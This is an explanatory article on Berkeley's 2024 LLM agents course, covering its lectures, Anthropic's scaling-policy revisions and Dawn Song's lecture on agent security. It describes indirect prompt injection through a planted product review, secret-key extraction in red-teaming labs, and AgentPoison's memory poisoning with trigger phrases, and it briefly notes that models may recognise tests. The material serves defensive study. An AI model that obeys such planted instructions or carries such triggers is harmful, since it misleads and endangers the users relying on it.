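# UC Berkeley's Fall 2024 course on large language model agents (CS 194/294-196) and its lectures on AI safety

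## What was the course, who taught it and what did it cover?

Large Language Model Agents (CS 194/294-196) was a course on AI agents at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 2024. Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, ran it with Xinyun Chen, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Berkeley students took it on campus, and anyone else could take it as a free massive open online course (MOOC). Both versions were based on twelve lectures between 9 September and 2 December, most of them by guests from AI companies. The first ten were about how to build agents and what to use them for. Ben Mann of Anthropic and Song herself gave the last two, which were mainly about safety.

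### What an LLM agent is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses actions, uses tools and reacts to the results to complete a task. The course defined an agent similarly. *Lecture 07*, an attendee's notes on the seventh session, describes an agent as something built on an LLM that makes its own plans and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, "over multiple iterations". Slides from Princeton NLP, Princeton University's language-processing group, give a simpler description, in which a computer takes the person's place in an ordinary chat with a chatbot.

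Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that crashes. The model first writes a short thought, for example that the fault is probably in the code that handles dates. It then issues an action, in this case a command to run the program's tests. The computer runs them and returns an observation, an error message with a file name and line number, which is added to the model's input. The model writes another thought based on the error, opens the file, changes the line and runs the tests again. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the agent gives up.

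An AI agent can delete a file or send an email before anyone checks its decision, whereas a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's advice. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in 2026 that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", while an agent can work for hours or days with credentials and internet access. His remarks appear in *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Models still make things up and write faulty code, and Inside Privacy, a blog on privacy law, highlighted a warning in the report's 2026 edition that people have less chance to step in before such failures cause harm when agents are involved. Anthropic's engineers wrote in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that the autonomy and flexibility that make agents useful also make them difficult to evaluate.

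### The organisers

Song's background is in computer security. Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*, a profile for a 2025 fellowship, lists AI safety and security first among her research interests and a MacArthur Fellowship among her awards. Chen earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 with Song as her adviser. The two had been publishing together since at least 2017 on adversarial attacks, which use inputs crafted to fool a machine-learning system. Both had therefore spent years studying how such systems fail when they put together the syllabus, most of which was about capability.

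Song also co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI), which ran the online course. Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Decentralization & AI*, a slide deck from 2025, describes the center as a campus-wide body with 18 faculty members and a second co-director, Christine Parlour, whose field is finance. The center's mission is mainly about decentralised technology, such as blockchains, which works without a single controlling party. That interest influenced the campus class, where one of the five tracks for student projects covered decentralised multi-agent systems.

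### The twelve sessions

Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind gave the first lecture, on reasoning, on 9 September. He argued that a model does better when it works through intermediate steps before it answers. One of his examples was a toy puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of a person's first and last names, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". A model tends to fail at this if it has seen only questions and answers, but tends to succeed if it has also seen the steps written out. *UCB CS294/194-196 Large Language Model Agents*, a student's notes, gives Zhou's theoretical explanation. A transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so much work in sequence before it produces a word. It can solve any inherently serial problem if it writes out enough intermediate steps, but if it has to answer at once, it needs enormous depth or cannot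 solve the problem at all.

Zhou also covered self-consistency, which means sampling several lines of reasoning and keeping the most common final answer. He acknowledged that irrelevant details in a question distract models, that the order of the premises changes their answers, and that they are poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. Chen had written papers with him on all three weaknesses.

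A week later Shunyu Yao lectured on the history of agents. He was first author of ReAct, the 2022 paper that introduced the cycle of thought, action and observation in the example above. According to an attendee's notes, *Lecture 02*, he described three levels of agent. Text agents take in text and respond in text, as the rule-based chatbot ELIZA did in 1966. LLM agents use a language model to choose the action. Reasoning agents use the model to think first and then act.

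The notes also give Yao's formal account of what ReAct changed. At step *t* an agent has a context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t), which records everything it has observed and done so far. A traditional agent picks its next action from a set A fixed by its environment, such as the legal moves in a game. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible string of language. When the agent picks a string from L, it is thinking, which adds the string to its context but changes nothing in the outside world. When it picks from A, it acts and receives an observation. Because L is infinite, the agent can think at any length about any subject, which no earlier kind of agent could do.

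Yao's closing advice was about reliability. According to a second set of notes, *LLM agents* (2024), Yao thought the field should care more about "getting simple things done reliably". Researchers often score agents by "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds. This measure suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but it is a poor one for customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer. If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a better than 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only about a 33 percent chance of succeeding in all five.

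On 23 September, two speakers covered the software that developers use to build agents. Chi Wang created AutoGen, a framework that breaks a job into conversations between agents, each of which can be a model, a piece of code or a person. Arize's *Microsoft AutoGen* lists him as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research that July. Jerry Liu of LlamaIndex spoke about assistants that answer questions from a company's own documents. The basic technique, retrieval-augmented generation, searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. According to *Lecture 03 (Part 1): Agentic AI Frameworks & Autogen*, Liu said that the simple version interprets queries poorly, uses no tools and has no memory, and that agents are meant to fill those gaps.

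Burak Gokturk's lecture on enterprise trends was the most commercial of the series. He covered Google's Gemini models and how a business can adapt a general model to its needs: further training on its own data, distillation of a large model into a smaller and cheaper one, and "grounding", which ties answers to retrieved sources to reduce fabrication.

Omar Khattab followed with DSPy, his framework for "programming rather than prompting" language models. He was then a research scientist at Databricks, according to AI Engineer, and was finishing a Stanford doctorate. A DSPy developer declares what each module takes in and should return, and supplies a few examples and a way to score results. An optimiser then searches for the instructions and demonstrations that score best, so the developer doesn't have to write long prompts by hand.

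Graham Neubig taught the session on software development. In December 2024 he was at Carnegie Mellon University and at All Hands, the company behind the coding agent OpenHands, according to Latent Space's *2024 in Agents*. He said that much of a coding agent's difficulty comes before it writes any code, because it has to find the right files in a large project, and that it then has to recover when its first plan fails. He also gave a short segment on safety, which covered three precautions: running the agent inside a sealed-off container, restricting its credentials, and auditing its actions afterwards.

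On 21 October Nicolas Chapados and Alexandre Drouin of ServiceNow, a company that sells software for office workflows, compared two ways for an agent to operate business systems. An API agent sends structured requests through an interface made for programs, while a web agent uses web pages as a person would. *Enterprise Workflow Agents* (2025) describes API agents as fast, with tidy inputs, but limited to what someone has already built an interface for. A web agent doesn't need such an interface, but because it can use any page a person can, it is harder to restrict.

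Yuandong Tian, a research scientist director at Meta's AI research lab, spoke on combining neural networks with symbolic solvers, which are programs that work by explicit rules. He gave a talk with the same title in Minneapolis that October, and the University of Minnesota's *CSE DSI Machine Learning Seminar with Yuandong Tian* includes its abstract. According to the abstract, language models accept any request in plain words but struggle with complex planning, while solvers guarantee a correct answer only if someone has first stated the problem precisely. Planning a trip with many cities and constraints requires both, so Tian described hybrid systems that combine them. More surprisingly, he also reported that on certain reasoning tasks, algebraic objects such as groups completely explain the solution a network reaches through ordinary training.

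Jim Fan, who led Nvidia's work on general-purpose robots, began his lecture of 4 November with a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, described in *Lecture 09*. They put two newborn kittens in a carousel, where one could walk about and the other rode in a basket. Both could see, but only the first controlled its movement. The walking kitten learned to coordinate sight and motion, while the passenger did not respond to a drop or avoid obstacles. By this analogy, robots need to act in a world and not just watch one, which makes their training data expensive. Fan described the data as a pyramid, with a large amount of internet data at the bottom, simulation data in the middle and a little expensive real-world data at the top.

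Percy Liang then spoke on open-source models and science. According to the one brief account of the session, in *LLM Agent*, he discussed the obstacles that API-only models create for research. Outsiders can query these models over the internet but cannot download them or examine their inner workings.

The last two sessions were about safety. Mann covered how to measure agents' abilities and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Lecture 12*, Song closed the course on 2 December with a lecture on how to build safe and trustworthy agents and how to base AI policy on scientific evidence.

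### Where safety came in

Safety was part of the course plan from the beginning. ACTION, a research institute at UC Santa Barbara in which Song is a co-principal investigator, announced the MOOC with a list of eleven topics from the course website. The ninth was "Privacy, safety, and ethics", and the tenth included human-agent interaction, personalisation and alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its users intend. According to the course description, the course would also discuss the "limitations and potential risks" of agents.

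Song also raised safety on the first day, before Zhou spoke. Her overview, in the notes titled *Lecture 01*, listed five challenges in deploying agents. Three were about ability: planning without mistakes, learning from feedback, and working with other agents. The fourth was safety and privacy, because attackers can manipulate LLMs, and the models can produce harmful messages and leak private data. The fifth was how people can control what an agent does. Campus students could make safety their main work, since it was one of the five project tracks.

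Even so, an online student who stopped after the tenth lecture would have heard little about safety beyond Song's overview and Neubig's precautions. The order makes sense for teaching, because it is hard to discuss the risks of a web agent with people who don't know what one is. But it also presents safety as something to consider once the agent works. Neubig's lecture shows that safety can instead be taught as part of building the agent, since his precautions are design decisions.

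### The coursework

On-campus and online students had somewhat different workloads. Those on campus had weekly readings, labs and a semester-long project in groups of five, according to Coconote's *Exploring Large Language Model Agents* (2024). These machine-generated notes garble the instructors' names but are clear about the course's structure. The fullest account of the online version is *LLM Agents MOOC*, a blog post by someone who took it. Online students had a quiz for each of the twelve lectures, a written article, three lab assignments and a hackathon. The blogger found the course more academic, and heavier on research papers, than a comparable series for practitioners.

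The hackathon ran from 21 October to 17 December, according to Berkeley RDI's *Meet with Sierra AI*, and was open to people online and in person. The blogger wanted to enter a chatbot that would answer questions about prescription drugs, but leading models already answered such questions so well that it was hard to find any they got wrong. It was also not obvious how to keep the chatbot from helping people who wanted drugs to misuse.

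In one lab, students used AutoGen to build a group of agents that summarised reviews of American restaurant chains. The other two labs covered red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Students tried to make a model reveal a secret key, and also tried to prevent a model from revealing one. The blogger got the secret out of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and concluded that "attacking is easier than defending". This is one student's experience with one small model, but there is reason to expect the same more widely, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to anticipate every approach.

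## What did Ben Mann teach about measuring agents and Anthropic's scaling policy?

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the eleventh lecture on 25 November 2024. He covered agents' abilities and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to measured ability. If the measurements are poor, a dangerous model can be released with weak safeguards.

The most detailed notes on the lecture, *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic's RSP*, are only an outline and contain mistakes. For example, they date two well-known pieces of Anthropic research to 2025, although both had appeared by January 2024. The notes are good enough to show which topics came up, but Anthropic's own documents are a better guide to the policy.

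### Measuring agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In his lecture, Mann raised the problem that benchmarks become obsolete. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the scores no longer distinguish them. Published tasks and their answers also tend to end up in the training data of later models.

One of the lecture's examples was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the files. A program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. The task counts as solved only if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.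 Nobody reviews the patch, so one with faulty logic still counts as solved if the tests miss the fault.

Anthropic reported in October 2024 that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by programmers. According to the lecture notes, the model beat OpenAI's o1 "across key benchmarks" and cost $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $15 for o1. These were Anthropic's figures for its own product, and both benchmarks named in the notes test coding.

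The lecture also compared the model's speed with people's. Claude 3.5 took seconds to finish tasks that took developers 30 minutes. The time people need is also a useful measure of difficulty, because longer tasks usually have more steps at which an agent can go wrong. This measure stays useful longer than a percentage, because testers can move on to tasks that take a day once models master half-hour tasks.

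SWE-bench has become less useful for measuring agents, much as the lecture would suggest. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that models now routinely score very highly on it, and describes a successor called DeepSWE with 113 problems in five programming languages. The problems come from private code to keep them out of training data. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified because, according to Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, scores had neared the ceiling, models had seen the material in training, and some tests were too narrow. The scores were not fully trustworthy to begin with, either. The Kang Lab at the University of Illinois found that flaws in popular agent benchmarks can cause performance to be misstated by up to 40 percent.

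Benchmarks and measurements of actual work can also produce surprisingly different results, as AI Engineer noted when introducing a talk by Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Becker discussed this difference using two METR studies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. The other study was a randomised experiment on how access to AI affects developers' existing work. METR reported in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they had expected to be faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the figure does not describe current agents.

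### The policy in November 2024

With the RSP, Anthropic wanted to give structure to hard decisions about safety, hold itself publicly accountable, learn how to make and improve such decisions, and offer a template to policymakers and other companies. *AI Safety and Security* (Lau, 2025), a slide deck from a Hong Kong university that credits Mann's lecture among its sources, lists these four aims.

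The lecture notes then describe AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms:

- ASL-1 is for small models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as chess programs.
- ASL-2 is for the large models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving unreliable instructions for bioweapons.
- ASL-3 is for models that people could misuse with catastrophic results, or that have a low level of autonomy.
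- ASL-4 and above are for more dangerous models that did not yet exist.

In this account, a level is a class of model. Anthropic had changed that definition six weeks before the lecture, when version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October. Version 2.0 defines an ASL as a set of safeguards, with a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The change let Anthropic match safeguards to particular abilities, since some call for better security but not for new limits on users.

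Version 2.0 had two capability thresholds, which were levels of ability at which Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. A model crossed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crossed the AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

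To quantify "dramatically", Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a further 2.8-fold and improvements after training a further 3-fold. Multiplying these (4.2 × 2.8 × 3) gives growth of about 35-fold a year in what Anthropic calls effective compute. Two years of such progress in a single year would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to a 1,000-fold increase.

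Cyberattacks had no threshold. Anthropic undertook to keep studying them and to decide later which safeguards they required.

### An example: help with biological weapons

Anthropic runs full tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon when that model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully tested. That means the new model has at least four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can also order tests at any time.

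The testers map out how an attacker might use the model, test its abilities, and forecast how much more capable it could become with further training. They use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They want to know how much further someone with a basic science background, funding and up to a year could get with the model than with the online resources of 2023.

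If the testers cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, Anthropic must act as though the model has crossed it, so an inconclusive result leads to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic then has to meet both ASL-3 standards. For deployment, it needs several layers of defence, and red teams must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. It must also find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk. For security, it must protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. The company expected the security work to take 5 to 10 percent of its staff.

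The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Before release, Anthropic must also check that the model doesn't need ASL-4 safeguards, although in October 2024 it had not yet written the thresholds for requiring them.

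If the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, Anthropic can use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. It might block some answers, send biology questions to a weaker model, or keep the weights on an isolated network. If these measures are inadequate, it must withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem is security. It must also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard is in place.

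Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

All of this relies on good tests, and some of Anthropic's had fallen short. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step, the subject of the course's first lecture. Such tests can underestimate a model's abilities and make it look safer than it is, though Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

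### Computer use

The lecture's case study was computer use, in which a model operates an ordinary computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic released a test version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, a week after version 2.0 of its scaling policy took effect. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the model scored 14.9 percent, while people typically score 70 to 75 percent.

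In *Developing a computer use model* (2024), Anthropic wrote that it had tested the model with its new computer use skill and that ASL-2 safeguards were still enough. It argued for releasing the skill early because computer use might make a future model with catastrophic abilities more dangerous, and it was better to find the safety problems now than to first add the skill to such a model. One problem it named was prompt injection, in which text on a web page contains instructions to the model that the user never gave.

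The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if what Anthropic learns from a weak agent is still useful with a strong one. The case also shows how narrow the RSP is, since an agent that deletes the wrong folder or posts something false may do real harm without coming near either threshold. Anthropic has to deal with such harms through its usage rules and product design.

### From version 2.1 to version 3.0

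Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also split the AI research threshold in two, with the lower level for models that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher and the higher for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

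Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic announced its first use of ASL-3 safeguards, for Claude Opus 4. Stamos's *AI Safety Part I*, slides for a Stanford course, also records this first use. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, which is how the rule about the burden of proof was meant to work.

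Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but criticized the timing of version 2.2, objecting to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet it. Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4. It says the main danger at this level is that many people get access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be right about the risk, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point that a company should not adjust a standard just before it has to meet it.

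By February 2026, the AI research threshold was also hard to apply. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling out that possibility with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The tests that supported the policy were becoming less useful, much as SWE-bench had.

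Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also drops the entry-level researcher threshold. The new AI research threshold is much higher and requires that a model be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

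In the bioweapons example, Anthropic still plans under version 3.0 to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, and expects them to be enough, but it makes no guarantee. If they fall short, it has no set duty to withdraw the model, delete the weights or pause training. Instead, it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

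Version 3.0's commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. They don't cover a model that helps with bioweapons but can't speed up AI research that much. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

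### Did Anthropic withdraw a promise to pause?

Critics say that it did, and the two texts support this. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to stop training comparable models if its security was inadequate, whatever its rivals were doing, but under version 3.0 whether it has to stop depends largely on what its rivals do.

Anthropic replies that it always meant the RSP to be a "living document". It also argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic had already raised this concern in a footnote to version 2.0, but that footnote would have applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave up the general commitment before this had happened, acknowledging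 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Because the board could always revise the policy, outsiders could never fully rely on it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, left open whether the change would do more good than harm, since that would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It valued the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

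Anthropic has since clarified, in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2 April 2026), that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The AI research threshold has been the hardest to settle. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. By that test, a model could cross the threshold even if overall progress was not speeding up, because AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic ruled this out in version 3.4, of 8 July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

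The Risk Reports have given critics more to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reasons its assessment might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covered METR's questions about the reports' methods and called the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

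In October 2026 Anthropic said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic has therefore held models back even without the fixed duty in version 2.0, although pausing general release is a narrower step than halting training, which that version could require.

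## What did Dawn Song teach about safe and trustworthy agents?

Mann's lecture covered how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A week later, on 2 December 2024, Dawn Song lectured on what attackers can do to models and agents, and how governments should respond to the risks of AI. The notes *Safe & Trustworthy AI Agents and Evidence-Based AI Policy* follow the order of her argument. Lau's slide deck has more detail but mixes Song's slides with other lecturers'.

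### Safety and security

Song began with the three classes of risk used in the International AI Safety Report. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, for example through scams, cyberattacks or bioweapons. In a malfunction, the system itself goes wrong, as when it makes biased decisions or escapes human control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs, privacy and the environment.

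She then distinguished safety, which means preventing harm that an AI system might do to the world, from security, which means protecting the system from people who want to damage or exploit it. For example, an agent has a safety problem if it deletes the wrong folder and a security problem if a thief can take its passwords.

In practice the two overlap. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safety measure, but it fails if an attacker can prompt the model into complying. Song therefore held that safety measures must withstand people trying to defeat them. According to *Lecture 12*, she argued in the December 2025 version of the lecture that attackers have always followed new technology closely and have sometimes been ahead of everyone else. She added that they have more to gain as AI controls more systems, and can do more damage with it as it becomes more capable.

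### How models leak data and lose their safeguards

An LLM can memorise parts of its training data word for word, especially passages that appear many times. The right prompt may get it to repeat them, and the lecture notes give social security numbers as an example. The notes also list two partial remedies. Deduplication removes repeated copies from the training data. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so no single record has much influence on the model.

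Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken safeguards. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through changes to its weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights again. A business that trains a model on its own documents may therefore accidentally weaken some of its refusals. Lau's deck cites a paper on this problem by Qi and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "even when users do not intend to".

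### How prompt injection works

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect one, which Anthropic named as a problem for computer use, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later. The user is then the victim and may never see the planted text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle. The agent opens the product page, and the page's text is added to the model's input. In one review, a stranger has written that any AI assistant should ignore the other reviews and call this the best kettle ever made. The input now contains the user's request and the stranger's, both in ordinary language, and the model has no reliable way to tell which to follow. If it follows the stranger's, the user gets a glowing summary and has no reason to doubt it.

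In their April 2026 talk, *Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI*, Song and White describe a more harmful version in which the planted review sends the agent to a phishing site. They compare the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on databases that worked because programs mixed commands with data. Programmers fixed it by keeping the two apart, but an LLM reads both in the same stream of text. The attacker also doesn't need to steal access, because the agent uses the access its owner gave it.

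### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep records of past tasks and search them when a new one arrives. A false record planted by an attacker can therefore influence an agent long after the attack, while a hostile web page may spoil only one task.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, tested this on three agents, one for driving, one for answering questions and one for managing health records. Song was a co-author. (The first author is Zhaorun Chen of the University of Chicago, not the Chen who helped run the course.)

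Each agent has a memory D, a list of past requests or facts paired with useful responses. When a new request q arrives, the agent finds the K entries closest to it in meaning, written E_K(q, D), and gives them to the model as examples. The agent's action is a = LLM(q, E_K(q, D)), so whoever controls the examples can strongly influence the action.

The researchers added 20 false records to the driving agent's memory of about 23,000, 4 to the question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 to the health agent's memory of about 700. They also looked for a short trigger phrase. These agents compare meanings by turning every request into a point in a mathematical space. A good trigger moves any request containing it to an otherwise empty part of this space, where the false records are its nearest neighbours. Requests without the trigger stay where they were, so the agent seems to work normally.

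When a request contained the trigger, the agent retrieved only false records in an average of 81.2 percent of tests. The attack had its full intended effect, such as a collision, in 62.6 percent. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by an average of only 0.74 percent. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80 percent, but only the retrieval figure is that high.

These results are for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now old models. The attacker also needed a lot of access, both to write to the agent's memory and to get the trigger into the user's request. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from November 2026, assumes a weaker attacker, who can't change the user's requests and can only tamper with something the agent reads during a task. The agent may then save the false information itself. Its memory after session *t* is M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is everything that happened in the session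 and U is the agent's method for updating its memory. Anything false in τ_t can pass into M_t, and from there into later sessions.

### Why Song thought the defences were weak

Prompt-level defences change or check the text that goes into the model. A developer can put markers around the kettle reviews and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, or repeat the user's request after the reviews. The developer can also scan the reviews for text that looks statistically odd, or have a second model check them for attacks.

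Model-level defences use training. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", for example, trains a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others, so the developer's rules should override text on a web page.

System-level defences restrict what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. Neubig's precautions, such as restricting an agent's credentials, work this way. Developers can also isolate applications from one another and control where information from each source may go.

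According to Lau's deck, none of these defences is effective against new adaptive attacks, and many make the model perform significantly worse. An adaptive attacker knows what the defence is and changes the attack to get around it. *AgentPoison* illustrates this with triggers that read naturally. When Chen and colleagues added a filter for odd-looking text, the attack still had its full effect in 47.2 percent of tests on the driving agent and 61.2 percent on the question-answering agent.

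The problem persisted in 2026. The programme for a June security workshop at Stanford (2026) includes a talk by Milad Nasr of Anthropic on how stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Still, the verdict seems too harsh on system-level defences. An agent that cannot send email cannot email passwords to a stranger, even if nobody detects the injection. An attacker can still mislead the agent, but the restriction limits the damage. In 2026, Song and White similarly called programmable control over an agent's privileges the most promising near-term defence.

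### Secure by design

For the longer term, Song proposed building systems that rule out whole classes of attack, so that defenders don't have to catch each one. This relies on formal verification, in which engineers prove that a model M of a system has a property P when it runs in an environment E. For a file server, P might be that nobody can read another person's files without permission. If the proof is correct, and the real system and its environment match M and E, no attack can violate P. The proof doesn't protect against attacks that P doesn't cover.

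Engineers have verified operating-system kernels and compilers in this way, but only with great effort. The proof for one kernel, seL4, took tens of person-years, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), which Song wrote with Guo, Potter and others. Updates to the software also require new proofs. Song hoped that AI would write the code and the proof together, and this now looks much more realistic. Early systems succeeded at only 3.6 percent of the proof tasks in Verina, a benchmark from her group, while Song and White report 96.8 percent for Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic.

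Song acknowledged that even with faster proofs, someone has to state exactly what a program should do before anyone can prove it correct. This is easy for a program that sorts a list, but nobody has a precise specification for a neural network that summarises reviews fairly. Agents combine ordinary code with neural networks, so formal verification can cover only part of them. Engineers might prove that the code around the kettle agent never lets it spend money without approval, but they could not prove that a fake review will never fool it.

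### Did AI help attackers first?

Song predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. One of her reasons was that attackers need to succeed only once, as in the red-teaming labs. Defenders also have to test a fix and install it everywhere, and meanwhile attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy a fix. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because a failed attack does them little harm, whereas a faulty automatic repair can break a working system.

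Song expected AI to favour attackers in bug-finding and in detecting attacks, but to favour defenders in building provably secure systems.

The best test so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them use the model to secure their own and open-source software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the comparison group, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch. But the number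 of exploited flaws didn't change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws.

This counts against the prediction, since defenders gained a lot and there is no sign that attackers gained from the extra disclosures. But attackers did not have Mythos. In 2025 Guo and colleagues had recommended early access for defenders to shift the balance, and Mosk's results are good evidence for that advice but weaker evidence about what happens when both sides have the same model. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the fixes, and slow installation was one of Song's main reasons for expecting attackers to do better.

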